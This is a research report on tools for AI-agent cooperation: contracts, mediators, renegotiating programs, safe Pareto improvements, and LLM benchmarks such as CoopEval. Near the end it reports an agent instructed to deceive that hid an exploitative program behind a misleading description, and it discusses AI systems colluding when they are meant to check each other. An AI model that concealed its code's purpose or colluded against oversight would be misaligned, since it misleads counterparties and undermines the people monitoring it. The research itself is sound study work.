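A player who plans to hunt hare gets 6 if the other hunts stag and only 4 otherwise, so this player also wants to say "stag". The other player therefore learns nothing from the word about what the speaker will do. In the Stag Hunt from the beginning of the report, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does, so has no reason to lie. According to Oechssler, however, experiments show that talk can help people reach the better equilibrium even in games like the one above, though it works less well when the two players' payoffs differ.

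Talk should be least reliable when each player prefers a different equilibrium, as in the game from Kalai and colleagues where two players must decide who gets an indivisible item. Each can insist or yield. If only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. Economists call this type of game a Battle of the Sexes.

If only one player can speak, the problem disappears, because the speaker says "I will insist" and the other yields. The economist Charness points out that the speaker here has no reason to deceive the other player, and that the outcome depends on who gets to speak.

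If both can speak, both may say "I will insist". Without talk, each player insists with probability 3/5 in the equilibrium that treats them equally, so they succeed 48% of the time and average 1.2. Now suppose that they first announce their plans simultaneously. If the announcements fit together, they follow them, and otherwise they choose at random as before. Let *q* be the probability that the other player announces "insist". A player is willing to make either announcement if

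3(1 − *q*) + 1.2*q* = 2*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 9/13, or about 69%. The table shows the results, including those for players who can try again when their announcements clash.

| Who can speak | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 1.20 |
| Both, once | 70% | 1.75 |
| Both, up to three times | 80% | 2.00 |
| Only one player | 100% | 2.50 (3 for the speaker, 2 for the other) |

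Adding rounds beyond the third hardly helps, because players who know they can try again become more stubborn. With three rounds left, each player announces "insist" 96% of the time.

*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues) reports experiments that produced the same ranking. One-way communication worked best. One round of two-way communication solved some of the coordination problems, and three rounds solved more. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) covers a version in which each player had private information. About 80% of people revealed it truthfully, and payoffs were again higher when only one player could speak.

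Platforms should sometimes let both sides speak rather than only one. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues included a game where both players preferred the same equilibrium but had a safer alternative. Two-way communication always led to the better equilibrium, while one-way communication did not, probably because each player needed reassurance about the other and a player who only speaks gets none.

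### Tossing a coin

When one player speaks for both, the speaker gets the better deal. A shared random draw can be just as reliable and treat both players equally. Suppose a platform offers only the two lopsided contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, "favour the first" and "favour the second". Owners who choose between them at random sign the same contract 42% of the time and average 1.70. If the platform publicly tosses a coin and both sign the contract it selects, they always match. One gets 10/3 and the other 2, so each expects 2.67 before the toss.

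The loser of the coin toss does better by accepting the result, so nobody has to enforce it. If the coin selects "favour the first", the second owner expects the first to sign that contract, and gets 2 by signing it too but only 1 by refusing. In the fight-or-relinquish game, by contrast, a coin toss works only with devices that bind the loser.

The owners still have to agree to follow the coin and agree on its odds. The platform can make this easier by announcing in advance which contract goes with heads. Owners who don't trust the platform can use the sealed-envelope method described earlier. In the insist-or-yield game, this method gives each player an average of 2.5, whatever number the other player puts in the envelope.

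### Using a mediator

Geffner and colleagues distinguish mediators that only send signals from stronger ones that can act for the players. A mediator that only recommends actions has the same limits as a coin toss. Drivers in Chicken will follow its advice on who should swerve, but players in the Prisoner's Dilemma will ignore its advice to cooperate.

A stronger mediator could publish this plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma: "If both players let me choose for them, I will cooperate for both. If only one does, I will defect for that player." Letting the mediator choose is then never worse than acting alone, and if both players do it, each gets 3. The flexible lawyer's rule was the same, but here both players use one mediator, so they can't fail by writing the rule differently. If two mediators compete and each cooperates only when both players choose it, the players have to coordinate again,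 this time on which mediator to use.

Writing a good plan is harder in Chicken. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to decide who swerves if both drivers hand over their choice, which gives each an average of 1. If the mediator always swerves for a driver who joins alone, the other driver can stay out, go straight and get 1.5. If it always goes straight instead, nobody gains by staying out, but a driver who stays out and goes straight by mistake is certain to crash. A milder plan is to go straight with probability *r*, so that a driver who stays out and goes straight gets an average of 1.5(1 − *r*). This is no more than 1 if *r* is at least one third, so setting *r* to one third deters drivers from staying out and reduces the chance of a crash after such a mistake to one third. Geffner and colleagues note that, with more players, mediators that act for them can also prevent groups from profiting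 by deviating together.

### Judging tools together

Some tools raise payoffs much more in combination than alone. The table shows the average payoffs of self-interested owners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without the three contracts. When one owner can speak, it names the contract that favours it, and the other owner signs the same one.

| | No contracts | Three contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can speak | 1 | 1.52 |
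| One owner can speak | 1 | 2.67 |

A designer who tested each tool separately would conclude that talk was worthless and that the contracts added only about 0.5. Together they add 1.67, because the contracts remove the temptation to defect and talk lets the owners agree on which contract to sign.

Another tool can reverse this gain. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, each owner can also commit to signing only one particular contract. If only the listener commits, and chooses "favour the second", the speaker has to accept it and gets 2 instead of 10/3. If each commits to its own favourite, no conversation can help, and both get 1. A designer therefore needs to consider every tool the agents will have, including commitments they can make outside the platform.

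## Limit the loss when agreement fails

Players who can't reach a deal can still reduce their losses. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 10. A war would reduce each country's payoff by 3, and the stronger country would win 60% of the time. If they fight, the stronger country expects a payoff of 3 and the weaker one expects 1. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, they expect 6 and 4. They have to agree on the odds to do this, but they can still disagree about who deserves the territory.

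### Instructions for a delegate

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how players act that leaves each at least as well off as they would have been in the original interaction, however it would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for owners who leave a decision to delegates, such as human negotiators or software agents. The owners trust their delegates' judgement but don't know how likely the delegates are to clash, so they can't tell whether a fixed compromise would be an improvement. An owner whose delegate would have won everything loses by accepting half.

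In their example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each country's delegate can demand the desert or yield it:

| | Other demands | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By default, both delegates raise an army, because a country without one risks invasion. If both demand the desert, they fight. The countries could instead tell their delegates to raise no army but to bargain as if a clash still gave each side −3, for example by paying the delegates according to the table. If both delegates then demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. The other three results stay the same. So the new instructions can't leave either country worse off, and both gain 4 whenever their delegates would have clashed.

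In the equilibrium that treats the countries equally, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries can see that they should accept the new instructions without knowing these odds.

The argument assumes that delegates never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other delegate does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The delegates therefore have to act on the −3. A delegate that acted on its country's true payoffs would always demand the desert, because without armies, demanding gives its country 1 more than yielding whatever the other delegate does. A country that would have got 2 could then end up with 1.

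Each country also has to know that the other has given the same instructions, or it might face an army without having one. Code reading can provide this assurance if each country submits a program that gives the peaceful instructions when the other's program does too, and otherwise sends the army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can result from a program equilibrium, provided the original way of playing gives each player at least their minmax payoff.

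A designer choosing between two versions of a platform has a similar problem, since each version may have several equilibria. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to such choices. Whether two people are better off playing Chicken or receiving $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken. But sometimes one game leads to a better outcome than another no matter how the players would play either one, and the designer can then choose it without predicting which equilibrium they would reach.

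### Programs that renegotiate

Owners who do have expectations about each other can still clash, even if their programs read each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, both owners get 0. Suppose each owner expects the other to submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but yields to any program that never yields. Each owner's best reply is then to submit a program that never yields, but if both do, the assistants pick different slots and both owners get 0.

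The remedy is a *renegotiation program*. It contains a default, which is whatever program the owner would otherwise have submitted, and a rule for replacing outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, play the default.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
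3. Find the replacement that each program's rule gives for that outcome.
4. If the two replacements are the same, play it. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

If both assistants' rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that willingness to renegotiate never lowers an owner's expected payoff if the owner is certain that nobody will punish it. No punishment means that whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other program treats the renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or has a different replacement in mind, the result is the same as with the default. If the replacements match, the owner does at least as well. So such an owner always uses renegotiation if it prefers the program that renegotiates when two programs offer the same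 expected payoff.

But the owners still have to agree on the same replacement, which could be as hard as agreeing on the same deal. To make this easier, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several acceptable replacements, and let the list depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap; otherwise, the defaults apply.

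The guarantee comes from outcomes that each owner can add to its list. DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term *Pareto meet minimum* for the pair of payoffs made up of each player's lowest payoff among all the game's efficient outcomes. Each owner adds the outcomes that give itself at least its own minimum and the other player exactly the other's minimum. The other player could have got that much by accepting its least favourite efficient deal, so the offer shouldn't make it hold out for more. If both owners add these outcomes, their lists overlap and each gets at least its minimum.

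The theorem says that owners always weakly prefer programs with these additions, even if they are wrong about what the other owner will submit. It has several conditions:

- Both owners know all the payoffs, and they submit their programs independently.
- The players can produce intermediate outcomes, for example with a shared lottery.
- Each owner is certain that the other program won't punish renegotiation, and that it will respond to the additions, if at all, only by adding outcomes of the same kind to its own list.
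- If the overlap grows by outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the current pick, the new pick is at least as good for both.
- An owner who expects the same payoff with or without the additions includes them.

### What the bound is worth

In the game with three contracts, an owner gets 10/3, 3 or 2 if both sign the same contract, and 1 if they clash. All three contracts are efficient, so each owner's minimum is 2. After a clash, the first owner's program accepts any outcome that gives the second exactly 2 and the first at least 2. The second owner's program does the reverse. The only outcome both programs accept gives 2 to each owner. The agents can produce it by tossing a shared coin. If it lands heads, both cooperate and each gets 3. If it lands tails, both defect and each gets 1.

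The table shows how this changes the average payoff if owners choose contracts at random with the same probabilities as before:

| Contracts on offer | Chance of signing the same one | Average if a clash pays 1 | Average if a clash pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.52 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 18% | 1.33 | 2.14 |

With renegotiation, the average can't fall below 2 however many contracts the platform adds, as long as every contract gives each owner at least 2. Code reading gives players more possible agreements to disagree about, but here it also reduces the loss when they disagree.

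How much this limits the loss depends on the most lopsided agreement available. Suppose the platform adds a contract under which one agent always cooperates and the other defects half the time. The contract pays 1.5 to the first agent's owner and 3.5 to the second's, so the guarantee drops to 1.5. If the programs can choose any actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the efficient outcomes include one that pays 4 to one owner and 0 to the other. The theorem then guarantees only 0, which is no use because mutual defection pays 1. A designer who wants a useful guarantee therefore has a reason to exclude very lopsided agreements.

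The bound is most useful when failure is worse than giving in completely. In Chicken, for example, a driver who swerves alone gets 0.5 and each driver gets 0 in a crash, so the bound guarantees each driver 0.5. But if two agents can divide 1 in any proportion and get nothing when they fail to agree, an agent that gives in completely also gets 0, so the bound guarantees no more than the agent would get if agreement failed.

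Two owners who can agree on 2 each may fail to agree on 3 each because both hold out for more. Suppose the first owner is sure that the second would accept the equal contract as a replacement, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the second would accept "favour the first" if that were the only one on offer. Holding out for "favour the first" gives the first owner 10/3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which is better on average than a certain 3 if *p* is above 75%. If both owners are that confident, both hold out and each gets 2.

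Even after repeated renegotiation, players can end up with barely more than the guaranteed minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in games where the players can't all get their best outcome, this can happen with any number of rounds, even when the players' beliefs meet the theorem's conditions. Each player expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round, and so makes only tiny concessions until then. Owners may often do better, but guaranteeing them a higher payoff would require stronger assumptions.

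### Cheaper clashes may encourage harsher demands

An owner has less reason to avoid a less harmful clash. If the payoff from a clash were 1, the first owner in the last example would hold out only if *p* were above 86%. The fallback lowers that threshold to 75%.

The fallback can lower the average payoff if it leads more owners to insist on their favourite contract. In the earlier example, where 90% of owners sign the equal contract and the rest insist on their favourite, the fallback raises the average from 2.62 to 2.81. But if it leads so many more owners to insist that the share signing the equal contract falls below 79%, the average drops below 2.62.

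The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did their work, discusses this problem in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. One answer is *participation independence*, which means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. A stricter condition is that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, meets only the first condition. Reading the agent's code can confirm that it meets the first condition, but the second is harder to check because it depends on what the owner would have written in other circumstances. The agenda leaves open whether agents need to meet the stricter condition.

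The agenda also identifies a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback to any program that follows the same renegotiation procedure. In the three-contract game, an owner who would have accepted the equal contract as a replacement could now refuse every contract except its favourite, knowing it will still get 2. This casts doubt on the assumption that the other side won't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only if the other side doesn't bargain harder in response seems to solve the problem, but the Center has yet to confirm this formally, so designers should not yet treat the guarantee as established.

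Another approach leaves the owners with just as much to lose from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose selling the savings to an outsider in advance. Suppose payoffs are in money and the owners in the three-contract game agree that their agents will always cooperate, which earns 6 in total. The owners still choose contracts, but only to determine how much each of them keeps. If they clash, each keeps 1 and the outsider gets the other 4. When owners choose at random as before, the outsider's share averages 2.96. If the outsider pays that much and the owners split it equally, each owner averages 3 instead of 1.52.

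Each owner still loses as much from a clash as before, so the owners have no new reason to insist. This works only if the outsider can't influence their choices and the owners don't commit to any choice before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

### There may be several improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that players may disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the desert dispute, one improvement might replace war with an even result, while another gives the whole desert to the first country whenever both sides demand it. The two countries would prefer different improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest accepting whichever improvement the other side requests, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. The country that accepts the other's choice gets the worse of the two deals but still avoids war. DiGiovanni and colleagues'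 bound requires less generosity, since neither player has to offer the other more than its minimum.

Giving players more ways to improve on a clash can make this disagreement worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

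### When nobody can inspect the delegates

The original proposal requires a delegate to act on payoffs that differ from its owner's real payoffs. If the delegate is a person or a large neural network, the other side may be unable to verify that it is doing so. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses commitments that others can check afterwards from the players' actions.

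In one example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. The countries agree in advance on a plan for each possible pair of choices, which may include a shared random draw. They then write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and carry out the plan for that pair.

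The plans turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table gives −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit its formula.) Every result is at least as good as before, and the choice on paper has the same structure as the original, so the countries have no clear reason to choose differently. The gains come from actions that neither country would take by default. If both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, a higher total than the 5 and 0 from the disputed part alone. They can share the gain by drawing at random who gets the 8.

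A court or concern for reputation could enforce such an agreement, because the countries only have to carry out the plan and nobody needs to know how they made their choices. Two owners whose agents run on language models could use the same method without reading any code, although they would still need a way to enforce the result.

### An early commitment can rule them out

All these methods require both sides to be free to replace a clash with something better. A program that demands 0.8 regardless of the other program's code can't accept a replacement, even one both sides would prefer.

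Sensible precautions can have the same effect. For example, a rule against changing its goals without human approval could prevent an AI system from adopting a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise target what its owner cares about. Suppose an agent has the goal of preserving a worthless file, and gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against its owner. A threatener then gains as much by threatening the file as by threatening the owner, and if it carries out the threat against the file, the owner loses nothing. The agenda suggests that an agent may have to adopt such a goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

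The theorem about renegotiation doesn't cover cases where one side commits first, because it assumes that owners choose independently. According to the agenda, unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the researchers have not checked this precisely. They expect advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worry that hasty commitments by people or earlier systems could prevent this. They plan to test whether current models recommend such commitments, and to compile a list of warning signs for developers.

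A platform can already require every binding demand to include a clause that lets both sides replace a clash with an outcome they both prefer. The clause doesn't change the demand, and it takes effect only if both sides accept the same replacement.

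## Test the tool with the agents that will use it

Game theory can show which outcomes a tool makes stable, but not which of them a particular set of agents will reach. In 2020, Hutter studied agents that learn by trial and error and are transparent to each other. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, these agents didn't converge to cooperative equilibria. One possible reason is that the copy-checking program must meet a copy of itself to earn more than a program that always defects, so a learner gets no reward for keeping it if no other learner has found it.

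In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced games that give agents a simpler signal. As Duclaux and colleagues describe these games, each program receives only a number measuring how similar the two programs are, and bases its probability of cooperating on that number. A rule such as "cooperate if we are similar enough" should be easier to discover than one that searches for proofs, and it can tolerate small differences between programs.

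Before language models, researchers had to build each agent for one particular tool, so they couldn't see how the same agent would behave with another. Language models made that comparison possible because they can play any game from rules written in English.

### Four kinds of tool and six agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of tool using six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that agents couldn't recognise a famous game by name. In most tests, every combination of agents played three times. Altogether, the agents made more than 50,000 decisions.

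They played four games in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium:

- A Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- A public goods game with three players, who each keep or contribute one unit. Every unit contributed gives each player 0.5.
- A Traveler's Dilemma in which players choose a number from 2 to 5.
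- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

With repetition, agents had an 80% chance after each round of meeting the same partner again, and they could see the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round but could see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also covered that partner's earlier partners. The other two tools were mediators that can act for players and contracts that set payments.

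The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
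| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not run |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not run |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a tool, every agent except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and did badly as a result. With a mediator or a contract, it had the lowest payoff of the six models, partly because it sometimes acted at random to stay unpredictable. So in this small sample, the newer models cooperated less than GPT-4o without a tool but made better use of one.

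The best tool depended on the game. Contracts beat mediators by 0.11 on average, but nearly all of that gap came from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the trust game, repetition did better than either.

The last column uses *replicator dynamics*, a model in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Here the strategies were the AI models, as if owners gradually switched to whichever ones earned the most. Selection made outcomes worse without a tool because it drove out the AI models that cooperated, whereas with a tool it drove out those that used the tool badly. For repetition, 0.59 is the relevant figure for a designer whose users will keep the agents they have, and a designer whose users switch freely can hope for something closer to 0.99.

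### What the averages leave out

These results are good news for designers, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection is still an equilibrium with every one of these tools. If everyone else defects and rejects every contract, an agent gains nothing by behaving differently. Each simulation of selection also began with equal shares of the six agents, and a population that began with agents that consistently defect might end up somewhere else.

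The test also made it easy for agents to agree. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and then they played under the winning one. The researchers chose this procedure because showing agents all the proposals at once would have created a severe coordination problem when the proposals were similar. The same problem cut the average payoff from 3 to 1.52 in the example with three contracts. The 0.80 is therefore a result for contracts combined with a vote, and a platform that offers contracts without a vote should expect less.

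With the vote, at least one proposed contract won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time in most of the games. Many of the contracts were also well designed. In the public goods game, 94% made cooperating a weakly dominant choice. The trust game was harder, and most models' contracts did this only 50% to 67% of the time.

A tool can also raise the average score while hurting an owner whose agent accepts bad terms. With contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 across the four games, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts and Qwen averaged 1.78. Without contracts, Claude averaged 1.04. Claude's result varied a lot between runs, so the size of its loss is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

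### A fuller record did not help

In theory, agents should do better with the fuller record. Suppose an agent defected in its last round to punish a partner who had defected earlier. The shorter record shows only that the agent defected, while the fuller one also shows why, so other agents can avoid punishing it. Tewolde and colleagues' proof that reputation can sustain cooperation with credible punishments relies on this extra information.

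The agents did worse with the extra information in all four games. About two thirds of the difference comes from the trust game, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.43. But the researchers also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, the agents did better with the shorter record in three of the five settings and with the fuller one in two. These results are weak evidence that extra information does harm, but they show that designers can't count on it to help.

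The agents also used the records in a way that undermined cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which could discourage defection. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent that expects this has little reason to build a good reputation.

### Stag Hunt reverses the ranking

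The researchers also tested a Stag Hunt in which each player got 5 if both hunted stag. Without a tool, the agents averaged 3.67. They averaged 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition, 4.89 with the fuller reputation record and 4.96 with the shorter one. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the other four games.

Contracts were the only tool that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Both averaged 3.53 with contracts, compared with 3.25 and 3.56 without a tool. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. With reputation and the shorter record, GPT-4o and Qwen averaged 5.00 and 4.93. This is probably because hunters in this game mainly need to know what the other will do. A record shows them that directly, and nobody gains by exploiting a partner who hunts stag.

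Contracts were the least useful tool in Stag Hunt, where the agents had no temptation to overcome. A designer who had tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma would have thought contracts were the safest choice.

Selection also brought the average in Stag Hunt to 5 without any tool, because the population shifted towards models that hunt stag. So if agents reach the best outcome in a test that combines selection with a tool, the designer has to check whether they would have reached it without the tool.

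### Models that read and write programs

Tewolde and colleagues left code reading for future work. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested it in 2025, starting with whether models can predict what a program will do. The researchers took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested versions with the names in the code replaced by meaningless strings.

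| Model | Original code | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 41.5% |

Changing the names had little effect, which suggests that the better models were following the logic of the programs. They made more mistakes with programs that act partly at random. Newer models have replaced all of these too, and probably read code more accurately.

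Even 88% accuracy would preserve most of the gain from cooperation. Suppose two agents in this report's usual Prisoner's Dilemma each want to cooperate with any willing partner, but each misreads the other 12% of the time and so defects. Each then averages 0.12 + 3 × 0.88 = 2.76, compared with 3 for perfect readers. But the benchmark covered only one simple opponent, and nobody had written the programs to mislead the model reading them.

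The next experiments did include deception. Two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played two games against each other. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. After each match, the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Each program could also read the other's current code during a match.

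The researchers gave each agent one of three goals. They told some only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to mislead the opponent where that would help. All three types did best against the cooperative agents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount of their payoff to the other two types, and the deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents.

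One deceptive agent in the Coin Game shows how reading code can help an exploiter. Its opponent always chose coins by the same rule. The agent read this rule in the opponent's previous program, copied it, and used it to predict each of the opponent's moves. It planned in writing to hide this by describing its own program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program had no comments and its functions had neutral names, so an opponent reading the code would have had to work out what they did.

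When the researchers applied replicator dynamics, the agents that simply maximised their score eventually took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population became either cooperative or deceptive, depending on the starting mix of agents, and both outcomes were stable.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to code reading. The programs used the opponent's text most in the first match, and much less after that. The agents adapted between matches instead, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's previous moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports no comparison with agents that couldn't see any code, so repetition alone might have produced much of the cooperation.

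The same problem affects a more encouraging experiment. DeepSeek-V3 wrote ten pairs of programs, writing the two programs in each pair separately. They were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 moves.

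This is much better than two versions of the copy-checker would do. But one model wrote every program, and its instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when in doubt. Running the same programs with the opponent's text left blank would have shown whether comparing code made a difference. Testing whether strangers' programs would also cooperate would require programs written by different models, preferably with different instructions.

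### How much agents can see

A designer may be able to choose how much agents learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this choice with eight fixed programs, including ones that always cooperate, always defect, simulate the opponent, or search for proofs. Each program scored 2 when both cooperated and 0 when both defected.

With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. Players always cooperated in the first, cooperated with each other 61% of the time and averaged 1.5 in the second, and always defected in the third. But every simulated population that began with a random mix of the eight programs ended up fully cooperative, partly because the proof-based program, like the copy-checker, can spread among defectors even when it starts out rare.

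This result held up fairly well when the researchers changed the set of programs. With one set of ten, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcome of two pairings among the original eight depends on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. If the answer differs from the one assumed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

The researchers then gave each program only a belief about which opponent it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with. They varied the required confidence and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

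Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was only 0.14 for programs that required 50% confidence, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. When the signal instead reflected how similar the programs' code was, the threshold at 50% confidence was 0.07.

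A small trial of partial transparency could therefore be misleading. If a designer tries a transparency of 0.3 and sees no benefit, 0.5 might still work very well. A successful trial with full access to code is also weak evidence of how agents will do on a platform that shows them only a summary. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, and the pattern is less clean if the question about proof lengths is answered the other way. Real agents also write new programs, while these populations could only choose among the ones they had.

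Duclaux and colleagues have a different use in mind for the thresholds because they worry about AI systems that collude when they should be checking each other's work. In that case the cooperative equilibrium is the bad outcome, and a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Two cooperative populations that clash

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* simulated selection among its nine plain-English strategies. As with the other tools, everyone taking everything is an equilibrium. But when the simulation strongly favoured strategies with higher payoffs, all 2,000 random starting populations ended up in one of two cooperative mixtures.

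About 80% of the populations reached a mixture that includes the strategy that punishes excessive generosity. The other 20% reached one that includes the rival strategy, which protects those who share with everyone. The starting shares of these two strategies were enough to predict the result for 91% of the populations.

Within either population, almost every encounter ends in sharing, so testing either one alone would reveal no problem. But the published decisions show that if the two populations met, agents from the larger one would take everything from agents in the smaller one about 29% of the time, and the reverse would happen about 13% of the time. Two companies could each train agents that cooperate with one another in-house and discover the conflict only after release.

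The strategies also depend on a language model to interpret them. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions. When two other models repeated them, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements all concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as too generous. So when agents describe their policies in words, the same policies can lead to slightly different outcomes if a different model reads them. Newer models have replaced these three as well.

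### How to set up a test

The simplest requirement is to run the same agents in the same games with and without the tool. If the tool comes with a vote, a chat channel or a record of past behaviour, the designer should also test these separately, because any of them could be causing the effect. The agents should have the instructions their owners will give them in practice. Kimi-K2 wrote quite different programs depending on its goal, so an agent told to maximise points in a test may behave differently for an owner who tells it to be polite.

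The choice of games matters as much. Each of these tests for a different problem:

| Game | What it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether the tool overcomes temptation | Agents still defect |
| Stag Hunt | Whether agents trust each other enough | Payoffs fall when the tool arrives |
| Chicken, or a choice among several contracts | Whether agents can settle a conflict over which good outcome to choose | Clashes become more common |
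| Prisoner's Dilemma with the harmful action H | Whether agents use the tool for threats | Any agent commits to using H |

The experiments above test the first two rows well but barely test the last two. None included Chicken, and the vote in *CoopEval* settled most conflicts over contracts before they could cause harm. The experiments are therefore better evidence that tools help agents resist temptation than that agents can handle the disagreements tools create.

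As with handwritten programs, the designer should use agents from different developers, have them all play each other, and report self-play separately. The designer should also vary the starting population. One run could start with nearly all agents defecting, and another could mix two groups that had adapted only to their own members. If the platform lets owners submit programs at different times, some agents should go first by making a commitment they can't change and showing it to the others.

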